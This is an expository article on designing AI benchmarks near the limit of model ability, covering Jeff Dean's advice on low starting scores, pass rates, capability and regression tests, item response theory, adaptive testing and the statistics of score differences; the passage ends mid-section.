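# Setting AI benchmarks near the edge of what models can do

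## What a benchmark score is, and the advice to start low

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Developers and outside testers give the same set to different models, or to successive versions of one model, and compare the scores. A common piece of advice is to make a benchmark hard enough that the best current models mostly fail. In *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a February 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Google's chief AI scientist, Jeff Dean, said that models initially score between 10 and 30 percent on the best benchmarks. How good the advice is depends partly on statistics and partly on what the test is for.

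Suppose a company wants to know how well a model repairs broken spreadsheets. It collects 40 spreadsheets, each with a known fault, and writes a program that checks whether the repaired file gives the right totals. Each spreadsheet is an item, meaning one question or task in the benchmark. A model's results vary from run to run, so the company lets the model try every item five times, which makes 200 attempts. If 30 succeed, the pass rate is 30/200, or 15 percent.

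A model can reach that 15 percent in different ways. One model might repair the same six spreadsheets every time and none of the other 34. Another might repair 30 of the spreadsheets once each in five tries. Both have 30 successes. But if the company counts an item as solved when any of the five attempts works, the first model still scores 15 percent and the second scores 75. If all five attempts must work, the second model drops to zero. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the first measure pass@k, for at least one success in k attempts, and the second pass^k, for success in all k. "Pass rate" on its own means the share of attempts that succeed, on one item or over the whole benchmark.

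The company mainly wants to know how well the model would handle spreadsheets other than the 40 it collected. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, models an ability as a hidden variable that causes the results on the test items. Going from score to ability is therefore an inference, and it can be wrong. The simplest cause of error is that the training data included the answers. To prevent this, developers use a held-out test, whose items they keep out of the training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a public version, in which the US standards agency tests models on previously unseen data.

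Machine learning also has a stricter meaning of the term, given in destiny-evidence's *Glossary*, under which developers hold the test set back from the whole development cycle and use it once, for the final estimate. A private test that a team checks every week doesn't meet this definition, even if none of its items reached the training data, because the team has been using the scores to choose between designs. Dean uses the term in the looser sense.

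### Choosing tasks for a very general model

The spreadsheet company knows what it wants the model for, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list in advance everything users will need it to do. Matthias Bethge, an AI researcher at the University of Tübingen, argues in Communications of the ACM's *How do you measure AI* that static tests of predefined abilities don't fully capture such versatility.

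The list also changes as models improve. Dean told Latent Space that a year earlier the models had been all right at simple coding jobs and poor at complicated ones, and that he began giving them much more complicated work once they improved. Other people do the same, and might now ask for a report on solar panel deployment around the world, which few would have tried a year before. A benchmark that faithfully sampled last year's requests would therefore be too easy for this year's model and easier than what users now ask for.

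Every benchmark for a general model is a sample that somebody picked by deciding which tasks to include and how hard they should be. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice paper from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises testers to define precisely what they want to measure before they start, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and to state what they leave out. It also says briefly that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are not useful for comparing models.

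Getting both decisions right at once is hard. In an interview in Asterisk's *Intelligence Testing*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic said he knew of no test that was unsaturated, correlated with a model's usefulness as a general-purpose tool, and likely to be comparable between companies.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that scores correlate strongly across benchmarks, even in domains that seem to have little in common. This makes the sampling problem seem less severe, because a result on one set of tasks gives some evidence about others. The reason for the correlation is less clear. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, raises the possibility that companies work on many domains separately before each release. If so, the correlation may not extend to tasks that no company is working on.

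### Dean's advice and the claims inside it

Dean gave the figures when an interviewer asked whether Google had its own test sets, since companies kept reporting results on the same public ones, with scores going from 97 to 99. He answered that public benchmarks have a limited useful life. The best ones have first scores of "10 to 20 or 30%, maybe, but not higher", and developers can then work on the underlying ability and raise the score to 80 or 90 percent. At about 95 percent, further effort brings "very diminishing returns", because either the model now has the ability or the test material, or something closely related, has leaked into the training data. Google therefore also relies on internal held-out tests of things its models cannot yet do.

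Dean was speaking in an interview, hedged the numbers with "maybe" and "or something", and offered no data for them. They are a rule of thumb from someone who has seen many benchmarks introduced and retired. Nothing in the interview suggests that a test starting at 35 percent is bad.

The idea is older than the interview. Konwinski (2024), in *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*, compared a good benchmark to the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code, which fail until the code works. The best models should score very poorly on it by design, so that research effort goes where it is most needed. Konwinski's example was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real faults reported in software projects. At the time, the leading system scored 12.5 percent and the runner-up 3.8 percent. Wei, in *Successful language model evals*, made the same case with GLUE and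 SuperGLUE, two language tests that models mastered so fast that researchers could no longer show big gains on them and stopped using them. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* recalls that it used to be "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero", whereas finding tasks that models have not already mastered now takes some cleverness.

Three claims are folded together in the advice, and one can accept any of them without the others.

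First, low scores leave room for improvement. A test that starts at 15 percent can rise by at most 85 points, compared with 10 for a test that starts at 90, and faulty items can lower both limits. Models can use up that room quickly. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, went from 30 or 40 percent (Anthropic gives both figures) to more than 80 within about a year.

The second claim is that when a score rises from a low start, say from 15 to 30 percent, the model has become better at the thing the benchmark is named after, by an amount people can interpret. Dean assumes this, but the blogger shash42 questions it in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, arguing that the habit of pushing launch scores as low as possible can itself make such a rise hard to interpret. The post traces the habit to Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, among others.

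Suppose a designer runs a strong model on a pool of items, discards the 70 percent it passes, and publishes the rest, so the launch score is zero. If the model's passes and failures were pure luck, with the same 70 percent chance of passing every item, a second model of equal strength would be expected to score 70 percent on the published test, and the apparent gain would not reflect any greater ability. As shash42 says, real results are not pure luck, and many of the discarded items may have been easier.

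The same problem appears in a milder case. Suppose a model always passes 60 of 100 items, never passes 20, and has an even chance of passing each of the other 20. It scores 70 percent on average. If the designer keeps only the 30 items it failed, these will typically be the 20 it never passes and 10 of the even-chance items. On a second run, the unchanged model will pass about 5 of those 30, so its score rises from zero to about 17 percent.

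Another worry is that models can gain points through shortcuts, without the intended ability. According to shash42, at least half of MMMU Pro, a test of questions about images, can be answered correctly without the image. A team that raises its score on such a test may only be making its model better at guessing from the wording. To address this, shash42 proposes that designers try every simple shortcut they can find on their own benchmark before release, and care about how low the score stays when they do. The objection is to making a low first score a goal in itself, not to hard tests.

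The third claim is that high scores stop being informative. This is usually called saturation, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines as the state where the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed on the test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported that its clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer showed gains in capability. Still, whether a score of 98 percent is uninformative depends on what the tester wanted to find out.

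### Four uses of a test

Testers who want to compare models, for instance to decide which one to buy, need a test on which the candidates get different scores. If all of them score 97 percent, or all of them score 2 percent, the buyer learns very little about which to choose. Otherwise the absolute level hardly matters, and a test on which the candidates score 45, 60 and 70 percent works well for this purpose even though it breaks Dean's rule.

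Tracking progress is harder, because one benchmark has to measure models of very different strength over a long period. A low starting score helps most here, but scores on any single benchmark still tend to approach the maximum, so Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index.

A third use is to rule out a dangerous ability, so the tester hopes the model will fail. Before releasing Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic stated that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research set out in the company's safety policy. Failure at an easy step that a dangerous project would require is strong evidence that a model cannot manage the project, but a model that fails a very hard test might still be capable of a good deal of harm. A hard test with a low starting score therefore leaves plenty of room for later improvement but rules out little today. Easier tests rule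 out more, until models pass them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer tell models apart, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which in theory matter most for real-world risk.

The last use is checking that nothing has broken after a change to the model, its instructions or the software around it. Large benchmarks are poorly suited to this. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026) write that developers new to working on the software around a coding agent often make the mistake of running a large end-to-end benchmark, then see the combined score move by a few points and have no idea why. Mullen and Gunderman often prefer narrow tests of whether a particular expected behaviour still occurs.

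### Capability tests and regression tests

Anthropic's guide uses this last point to distinguish capability tests from regression tests. A capability test covers tasks that the system mostly fails, and it should start with a low pass rate, which gives the team "a hill to climb". A regression test covers tasks that the system already handles, and its pass rate should stay close to 100 percent, so that any fall is a sign of damage. Dean's advice concerns capability tests, since a regression test that started at 15 percent would be useless.

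A high pass rate makes damage easier to see because the score varies less by chance. Over 100 independent attempts, chance alone moves a 50 percent pass rate by about 5 points from run to run (one standard error), and a 99 percent pass rate by about 1 point. A fault that causes five more failures per hundred attempts is therefore hard to distinguish from chance at 50 percent but easy to detect at 99 percent.

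The same tests can serve both purposes at different times. In Anthropic's account, a team writes tests for an ability before the product has it, then improves the product until the pass rate is high. The tests then "graduate" into the regression suite, which the team runs continuously. They first measure whether the system can do the task at all, and later whether it still does so reliably. Some of Anthropic's features begin as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months, and the team reruns the capability tests on each new model to see which bets were right.

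Dean's stopping point of 80 or 90 percent is probably too early to graduate items into a regression suite. If a model passes an item on 90 percent of attempts, it passes three times in a row only 73 percent of the time (0.9³), and at 80 percent it does so only 51 percent of the time. A regression suite built from such items would constantly raise false alarms. A team could graduate only the items that the model passes every time and keep working on the rest, or it could wait until the whole set is reliable. Dean's rule treats the work needed to get there as poor value, but for a customer-facing product it may be the most valuable part.

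Regression tests can also come from failures in use. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends that the team responsible write a test for each failure in a live product and keep it in the suite permanently. If a later change to the agent's configuration lowers the pass rate, someone reviews the change before it goes in.

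## Why items a model sometimes passes carry the most information

Items that a model always passes or never passes are poor evidence of how able it is, though the ones it always passes are useful in a regression suite. Educational testers worked out why long before anyone tested language models. Their method, item response theory, uses the record of who passed which items to estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, date its foundations to the 1960s, when Georg Rasch published the simplest version, and note that international school assessments such as PISA now rely on it.

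### Ability, difficulty and the pass rate

Rasch's version gives every test-taker a single number for ability, written θ, and every item a single number for difficulty, written b. Both lie on one scale, and the chance of a pass, p, depends only on the distance between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, p is 50 percent. A model one unit above an item's difficulty passes it 73 percent of the time, and a model three units below passes it about 5 percent of the time. The scale has no natural zero, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change p. Versions for multiple-choice tests add a term for guessing.

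Nobody can observe a model's ability θ or an item's difficulty b directly. Instead, a tester gives several models the same items, and a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Raw failure rates are a worse measure of difficulty because they depend on which models took the test. For example, an item that half of a weak group failed is probably easier than one that half of a strong group failed.

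The method assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's ability on the test, and that among models of equal ability, passing one item doesn't make passing another more likely. A set of broken spreadsheets that all contained the same fault would violate the second assumption, because a model that could repair one would tend to repair them all.

It is a little awkward to say that a person has a 15 percent chance of passing a particular question, since someone who sees it twice remembers it. Chen and colleagues describe how an older theory of testing avoided this problem by imagining that the person took the test infinitely many times and forgot the items in between. A language model that starts each run afresh can actually be tested repeatedly without remembering the items. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports that, across five separate sessions with the same model and settings,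 the success rate on a given problem hardly varied beyond sampling noise. An item's pass rate for a given model is therefore stable enough to estimate by repeated attempts.

### How much one attempt reveals

Suppose a tester sees one pass or failure and wants to know θ. Two things matter: how strongly the pass rate responds to ability, and how noisy a single result is. The slope of the logistic curve at any point happens to be p(1 − p), and the variance of a single pass or failure is also p(1 − p). Fisher information, the usual statistical measure of how much a result narrows an estimate, is here the slope squared divided by the variance:

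information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

An item carries the most information when the model has a 50 percent chance of passing it. The chance of passing changes fastest with ability at that point, and the information formula squares this slope, so its effect outweighs the noise in a single result, which is also greatest at 50 percent. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) also reports that information is highest at 50 percent and approaches zero when the outcome is nearly certain.

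| Pass rate on each item | Information per attempt | Items needed to match 100 items at 50 percent (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.0475 | 526 |
| 10 percent | 0.09 | 278 |
| 20 percent | 0.16 | 156 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80 percent | 0.16 | 156 |
| 90 percent | 0.09 | 278 |
| 95 percent | 0.0475 | 526 |

Information from independent attempts adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. A hundred items that the model passes 50 percent of the time give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2 units. A hundred items that it passes 5 percent of the time give a total of 4.75 and a standard error of 0.46 units, more than twice as large.

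This is consistent with the argument for regression tests, that a five-point fall from a 99 percent pass rate stands out from chance, because that argument fixes the fall in points rather than the loss of ability. A fall from 99 to 94 percent is a loss of more than 1.8 units of ability, while a fall from 50 to 45 percent is a loss of 0.2 units. Items with high pass rates are best for finding a fault such as a tool that crashes on one attempt in twenty whatever the item, and items with pass rates near 50 percent are best for detecting a small change in ability.

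### Items that separate models more sharply

Some items are better than others at telling a weaker model from a stronger one. The two-parameter version of the theory gives each item a second number, discrimination, written a, which sets how steeply the pass rate climbs with ability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

The information becomes a²p(1 − p), where a is the item's discrimination and p is the model's chance of passing. When that chance is 50%, an item with a discrimination of 2 provides 1.0 units of information, four times as much as an item with a discrimination of 1. This advantage holds only when the model's ability is close to the item's difficulty. For a model two units above that difficulty, the item with a discrimination of 2 provides only 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the other.

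Low discrimination often means that something is wrong with the item. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) found that many of its low-discrimination items had wrong answer keys. When the key is wrong, being good at the subject doesn't help a model get the item marked correct.

Under pass-or-fail grading, an item carries the most information when the model has a 50 percent chance of passing it, but partial credit can change this. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 820 problems, most of them graded on several separate criteria. In its formula, the standard error of a model's ability depends only on the discrimination of the problems attempted and a single noise level, not on how well the model did. A very hard problem therefore reduces the standard error as much as a medium one with the same discrimination. The formula assumes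 that scores are equally noisy at every level after a transformation that stretches the two ends of the percentage scale. This assumption is convenient but probably weak for answers that meet none of the criteria.

### A low start compared with a high one

The table is symmetric around 50 percent, so an item that a model passes 15 percent of the time and one that it passes 85 percent of the time both have a value of 0.1275, about half the maximum. If a developer only wants to measure today's model, Dean's recommended first score of 10 to 20 or 30 percent is no better than 80 or 90 percent, and a score of 50 percent is better than either.

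A low starting pass rate becomes an advantage as models improve. If every item begins at 15 percent, each gain in ability makes the items more informative until the pass rate reaches 50 percent. They then become less informative, but don't fall back to their original value until the pass rate reaches 85 percent, after a total gain of about 3.5 units. Items that begin at 50 percent reach 85 percent after half that gain, and items that begin at 85 percent lose information from the first improvement onwards. Because a low start makes the first measurement somewhat less precise, it is worthwhile only when the model is expected to improve.

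All of this concerns the pass rate on single items, and a benchmark score is an average over many of them.

### Two benchmarks that both score 15 percent

A model can score 15 percent on two 100-item benchmarks in different ways. On the even benchmark, it passes each item 15 percent of the time. On the split benchmark, it passes the same 15 items every time and never passes the other 85.

Now suppose the model's ability rises by one unit. On the even benchmark, the pass rate of every item rises from 15 to 32 percent, and so does the score. On the split benchmark, the score rises only from 15.1 to 15.2 percent. This calculation takes "never" to mean an initial pass rate of 0.1 percent and "every time" to mean 99.9 percent, because the logistic formula never gives exactly 0 or 100 percent.

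That calculation gives every item a discrimination of 1. If the 85 failed items were much more discriminating, they could be only slightly too hard for the model, and a small gain in ability might let it pass dozens of them at once. A developer couldn't tell from the current results whether this was the case or the items were far too hard. If the developer relied on the split benchmark, they would see flat scores and possibly a sudden jump, without warning of when it would come.

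A tester needs a second run to tell the two benchmarks apart, because a typical single run on either gives about 15 passes and 85 failures. On the second run, the model passes the same 15 items on the split benchmark, but on the even benchmark it passes only two or three of its original 15 again. Chance also moves the total score on the even benchmark by about 3.6 points from run to run (one standard error), while the split benchmark's total stays the same. The split benchmark's total is steady because it hardly responds to changes in the model, but a tester who looked only at the totals might mistake that steadiness for precision.

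Real benchmarks lie somewhere between these extremes, and a rule from statistics shows how much the difference matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the noise in a score into prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from having drawn one set of questions and not another. The law of total variance connects them. For pass-or-fail items, with S as the benchmark score, it gives:

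average of p(1 − p) over the items = S(1 − S) − variance of p across the items

The left-hand side is the average information per item in the one-parameter version. The score therefore fixes only the maximum of this average, which is 0.1275 at a score of 15 percent. Any spread in the items' pass rates lowers the average below that maximum. The even benchmark reaches the maximum because it has no spread, while the spread in the split benchmark lowers the average to zero.

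*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that came fairly close to the split case. It attempted each of 128 tasks eight times, and about 20 percent of the attempts succeeded. It never solved 83 of the tasks, solved 10 every time, and solved the remaining 35 only in some runs. If every task had been equally likely to succeed, only 22 or 23 should have gone unsolved. The 10 reliable tasks account for 80 of the agent's 200 successes, so the 35 uncertain ones account for 120, a pass rate of 43 percent. Most of the benchmark's information comes from those 35 tasks. Going by the agent's reported run-to-run noise, the average information per attempt was about a third of the maximum for a score of 20 percent.

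How even or split a benchmark is depends on the model as well as the items. In *Bank-World* (2026), three models each tried 25 banking tasks eight times:

| Model | Tasks never passed | Tasks sometimes passed | Tasks always passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 |
| Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Grok | 5 | 19 | 1 |

Opus had the most tasks it always passed and the most it never passed. That leaves 11 of the 25 tasks on which a developer could easily see Opus improve, compared with 19 for each of the other two models.

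Eight attempts per item show the general pattern but are too few to classify every item. A model that passes an item 25 percent of the time will fail it eight times in a row about one time in ten. On the even benchmark, the model would fail all eight attempts on an average of 27 of the 100 items, although it has some chance of passing each one.

Some evidence also suggests that models improve mainly on items they already pass sometimes. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) describes training a model by trial and error, mostly on problems it solves some of the time. Training raised the share of test problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts from 12.8 to 15.1 percent. Before training, it had already solved most of the newly reliable problems in 12 to 15 of the 16 attempts. The trained model also solved about 36 problems that the untrained one had never solved, but two training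 runs with identical settings differed by about 32 such problems, so most of those changes were probably luck. If this is typical, a split benchmark is poorly suited to detecting early progress, because it has no items that the model passes only some of the time.

### Benchmarks as distributions over difficulty

The even and split benchmarks differ only in how hard their items are for the model. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to describe any benchmark. It places every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, gives each equal weight, and treats the score as the model's average performance across them.

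Sun and colleagues use the term "measure mismatch" for a gap between the difficulty of a benchmark's items and the difficulty of the tasks its users care about. If most items are easy and users care about hard tasks, two models can get similar scores but perform very differently in use. The paper measures the mismatch as the average distance the items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the distribution the tester wants. It proves that the error in the measured difference between two models is at most this distance times the steepest rate at which the difference changes with difficulty. When the true difference is larger than this bound, the benchmark ranks the two models correctly.

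The other fault is a coverage gap, a range of difficulty with no items in it. Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only on tasks within a range no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, then in the worst case no statistical test can detect the improvement better than chance, however many times the tester repeats every item. This is because the whole improvement could fall inside the gap, leaving the pass rate on every existing item unchanged. If the range is wider than the largest gap, at least one item must fall inside it, and enough attempts at that item will reveal the improvement.

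They then estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks. For most of these they ran 12 models, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and for four benchmarks of agent tasks they used existing results from other models. Because they had no particular target, they compared each benchmark's item difficulties with an even spread over the scale. Ten benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, and eight had a single gap covering at least a tenth of the scale. In nine, the five largest gaps together covered at least 30 percent of the scale.

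| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap | Five largest gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 | 0.127 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software faults) | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 | 0.469 |
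| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| AMC 2023 (contest mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 | 0.539 |

Adding items tends to close gaps, but it doesn't reduce mismatch if the new items are like the old ones. ScienceQA has over 4,000 items and the largest mismatch of the 25 benchmarks. The gap figures are less certain than the mismatch figures because the largest gap depends on the estimated difficulty of only two neighbouring items. A gap estimated at 0.12 could easily be 0.09.

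Mismatch seems to affect results. Sun and colleagues removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks until the rest were spread more evenly, then compared each benchmark's ranking of models with the average ranking on the other seven. The correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, whereas removing the same number of items at random raised it only to 0.895. Most of the gain came from two benchmarks, and the study ranked only 12 models.

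The gap theorem is harder to apply, because it allows an improvement to affect one band of difficulty and nothing on either side. The one-parameter formula that Sun and colleagues use to estimate difficulty rules this out, because a rise in ability, θ, raises the pass rate on every item. Suppose the easiest and hardest items lie 6 units apart, so that a gap covering 0.15 of that range is 0.9 units wide. A model whose ability falls in the middle of that gap has a 61 percent chance of passing the item just below it and a 39 percent chance of passing the item just above. Each item provides 0.238 units of information, against a maximum of 0.25, so the gap loses almost no information. Gaps of this size could hide much progress only if ability were more than a single number or the items were far more discriminating. Sun and colleagues tested both possibilities. The one-parameter version gave the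 better balance of fit and simplicity on 21 of the 25 benchmarks, and versions with several abilities mostly failed to produce stable estimates. But most of the data covers only 12 models, so this is weak evidence that one number is enough.

Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread is the safest target when a tester has no idea where on the scale two models will differ. A developer of a leading model has a fairly good idea, so an even spread wastes items. Suppose a tester has 100 items with a discrimination of 1. If every item's difficulty equals the model's ability, their total information is 25. If the difficulties are spread evenly over ten units centered on that ability, the total is about 10. But if the model then improves by three units, the concentrated set's total falls to 4.5, while the spread set still gives 8.8.

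Designers can fill a gap by rewriting existing items to a target difficulty. Testers who want both precision today and coverage later can also keep a large pool of items and give each model only part of it.

### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's earlier answers. The tester first estimates the difficulty of every item from the results of earlier models. A new model starts with an item of medium difficulty. After each answer, a program re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused item expected to reveal the most about a model at that level, so a pass usually leads to a harder item and a failure to an easier one. The test ends after a set number of items or once the ability estimate is precise enough.

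The psychometrician Frederic Lord argued for this rule in 1980. *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) proves that it is asymptotically optimal, meaning that as the test gets longer, no other way of choosing items gives a more precise estimate. The share of items passed doesn't work as a score, because a well-matched test brings every model to around 50 percent. The tester instead reports the estimated ability or uses it to predict what the model would have scored on the full pool.

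Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six language models, testing 61 to 94 copies of each, saved at different points in training. They used six benchmarks and estimated the items' difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 other models. As training went on, the program moved from very easy items to hard ones. To check the quality of the scores, they measured how much the results varied between successive copies and how much a copy's rank differed between two benchmarks of the same ability.

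| Method, with 50 items per benchmark | Distance between ranks | Fluctuation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage score | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Random items, ability score | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Adaptive items, ability score | 8.8 | 6.5 |

Lower numbers are better in both columns. Most of the improvement in ranking comes from the ability score, and most of the reduction in fluctuation comes from the choice of items, as one would expect if informative items make the estimate more precise. With 500 items per benchmark, the adaptive method was only slightly better at ranking than a plain percentage (8.3 against 9.1), but it still halved the fluctuation.

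Results from a working product are less favorable, with the adaptive method losing to random selection when few questions were used. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tested an agent at Meta that answers questions about data. Its benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The study used 287 past runs to estimate each question's difficulty, then tried to predict the full scores of 287 later runs from a subset of the questions. The simplest adaptive method picked questions by p(1 − p), as the one-parameter theory recommends. With 50 questions, its average error was 6.46 percentage points, compared with 4.41 for questions picked at random. With 100 questions the two methods were about level, at 2.92 and 2.94, and with 200 the adaptive method had the smaller error, at 1.37 compared with 1.79.

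The method probably started poorly because She and Lin wanted the score on the whole benchmark. A few questions near the agent's level can estimate its ability precisely, but predicting the other 469 results from that one number works only if the number describes the agent well. A version that gave each agent several abilities and each question a discrimination value did much better, with an error of 1.97 points at 100 questions.

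She and Lin also tested whether a developer can skip questions whose outcome is nearly certain. They skipped questions whose result had stayed the same throughout the past week and reused the old result, which left 82 percent of the questions to run. The ranking of the runs barely changed, with a correlation of 0.997, so the skipped questions had done little to separate one version of the agent from another. But the estimated score was off by 0.81 points, slightly more than the error from running a random 77 percent of the questions. Presumably some of the results they reused had changed.

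Meta's team deployed fixed subsets instead of either method, with questions chosen to cover the whole range of difficulty. At 200 questions, the subsets' error (1.40 points) was nearly the same as that of the simple adaptive test. Every version of the agent gets the same questions, so developers can see which ones a new version has started to fail. They can also run all the questions at once instead of waiting for each answer before choosing the next.

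Adaptive testing has a further weakness when the model being tested is the strongest yet. The method relies on estimates of item difficulty, which come from the results of models that have already tried the items. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items that no earlier model solved all get practically the same maximum difficulty. A model better than its predecessors would quickly reach those items, and the program would have no basis for choosing among them. The researchers recommend regularly re-estimating the difficulties with results from newer models, which means that a tester can identify the best items for a new leading model only after models of about that strength have attempted them.

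## What a rise from 10 to 20 percent shows

Most developers report a plain percentage instead of an ability estimate, so readers have to work out what a change in it means. Suppose a model scores 10 percent on a benchmark and its successor scores 20. The successor solves twice as many items, or ten more in every hundred. The odds of success rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) rise by 0.81.

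Log-odds are the least familiar of these readings, but they fit item response theory. In the one-parameter version, the log-odds of passing an item equal θ − b, the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. If every item is equally hard, a rise from 10 to 20 percent means ability has grown by 0.81 units, as does a rise from 80 to 90. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, so the score changes more slowly as ability grows. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 units, the same rise from 10 to 20 percent takes a gain of about 1.2 units.

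| Rise in score | Points | Successes multiplied by | Failures multiplied by | Log-odds gain | Standard errors (200 items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 percent | 10 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 2.8 |
| 45 to 55 percent | 10 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 80 to 90 percent | 10 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 2.8 |
| 90 to 95 percent | 5 | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| 95 to 97 percent | 2 | 1.02 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.0 |

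Which column to read depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that gives a model 1,000 jobs a week and checks every result should look at points, since ten more points means 100 more finished jobs wherever the score started. A company that lets the model work unsupervised may care more about how many jobs it completes between failures. A rise from 90 to 95 percent cuts failures from one in 10 jobs to one in 20, while a rise from 10 to 20 percent hardly changes how often they happen. A developer who wants to know how much the model itself improved should probably start with log-odds, which treat successes and failures alike.

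### How much of the rise could be chance

A score on 200 items estimates how the model would do on all the similar items the designer might have written, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) bases its statistics on this idea. For a score S on n independent items, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/n). With 200 items, that is 2.1 points at a score of 10 percent and 2.8 points at 20 percent. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here 3.5 points, so the ten-point rise is about 2.8 standard errors. If the two models were equally able, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about once in 200 comparisons.

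On a 200-item test, a rise from 95 to 97 percent is only 1.0 standard error, and chance alone produces a gap at least that large about three times in ten. Yet the rise is larger in log-odds than one from 45 to 55 percent, so it may well reflect a bigger improvement in the model. The test would need about 1,500 items to show it as clearly as 200 items show a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

On 200 items, a rise from 10 to 20 percent can safely be taken to mean that the true success rate went up, but not that it doubled. The 95 percent interval for the rise runs from 3 to 17 points. The interval for the ratio runs from 1.2 to 3.3, so the true success rate may have grown by only a fifth or more than tripled.

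These figures treat the two scores as independent, which wastes information if both models were tested on the same items. Some items are easy for both models and some are hard for both, and that shared variation cancels when the tester subtracts one model's result from the other's on each item. Miller shows that this paired analysis lowers the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between the two models' pass rates across items, divided by the number of items. Pairing helps more when the same items tend to be hard for both models, and it doesn't help if each model's pass rate is the same on every item.

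Suppose the old model passed 20 of the 200 items and the new one passed 40. If the new model passed only 4 of the old model's 20, the overlap expected by chance, the rise is still 2.8 standard errors. If it passed 15 of them, the rise is 3.8 standard errors, and if it passed all 20, it is 4.7. Pairing also helps when scores are near 100 percent, but less than the formula suggests. If a new model keeps all of the old model's 190 passes and adds 4, the rise from 95 to 97 percent is 2.0 standard errors. But only four items changed, and if each were equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight.

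A benchmark score is less precise when the items are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misinterprets a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that allowing for this clustering raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The correction nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, but increased it by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

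Repeated attempts at the same item also form a cluster. The spreadsheet company that tried 40 files five times each had 200 results but only 40 independent items. If its model repairs the same six files every time and never repairs the others, the formula for 200 independent items gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure is 5.6. Repetition does reduce the noise from a model's varying answers. In Miller's example, with pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, two attempts at each item cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few attempts at each file, the company would do better to collect more spreadsheets.

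Published results often don't account for this. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, points out that when one model is tested twice, its two scores can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical testing software reports standard errors that are 40 to 60 percent too small. If that were true here, the apparent rise of 2.8 standard errors would really be between 1.1 and 1.7.

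### How long a test lasts

In the table, a rise from 10 to 20 percent and a rise from 80 to 90 percent have the same log-odds gain and the same number of standard errors, so none of this favors a low start over a high one. The case for starting low is that the test stays useful for longer, and we can roughly estimate how much longer.

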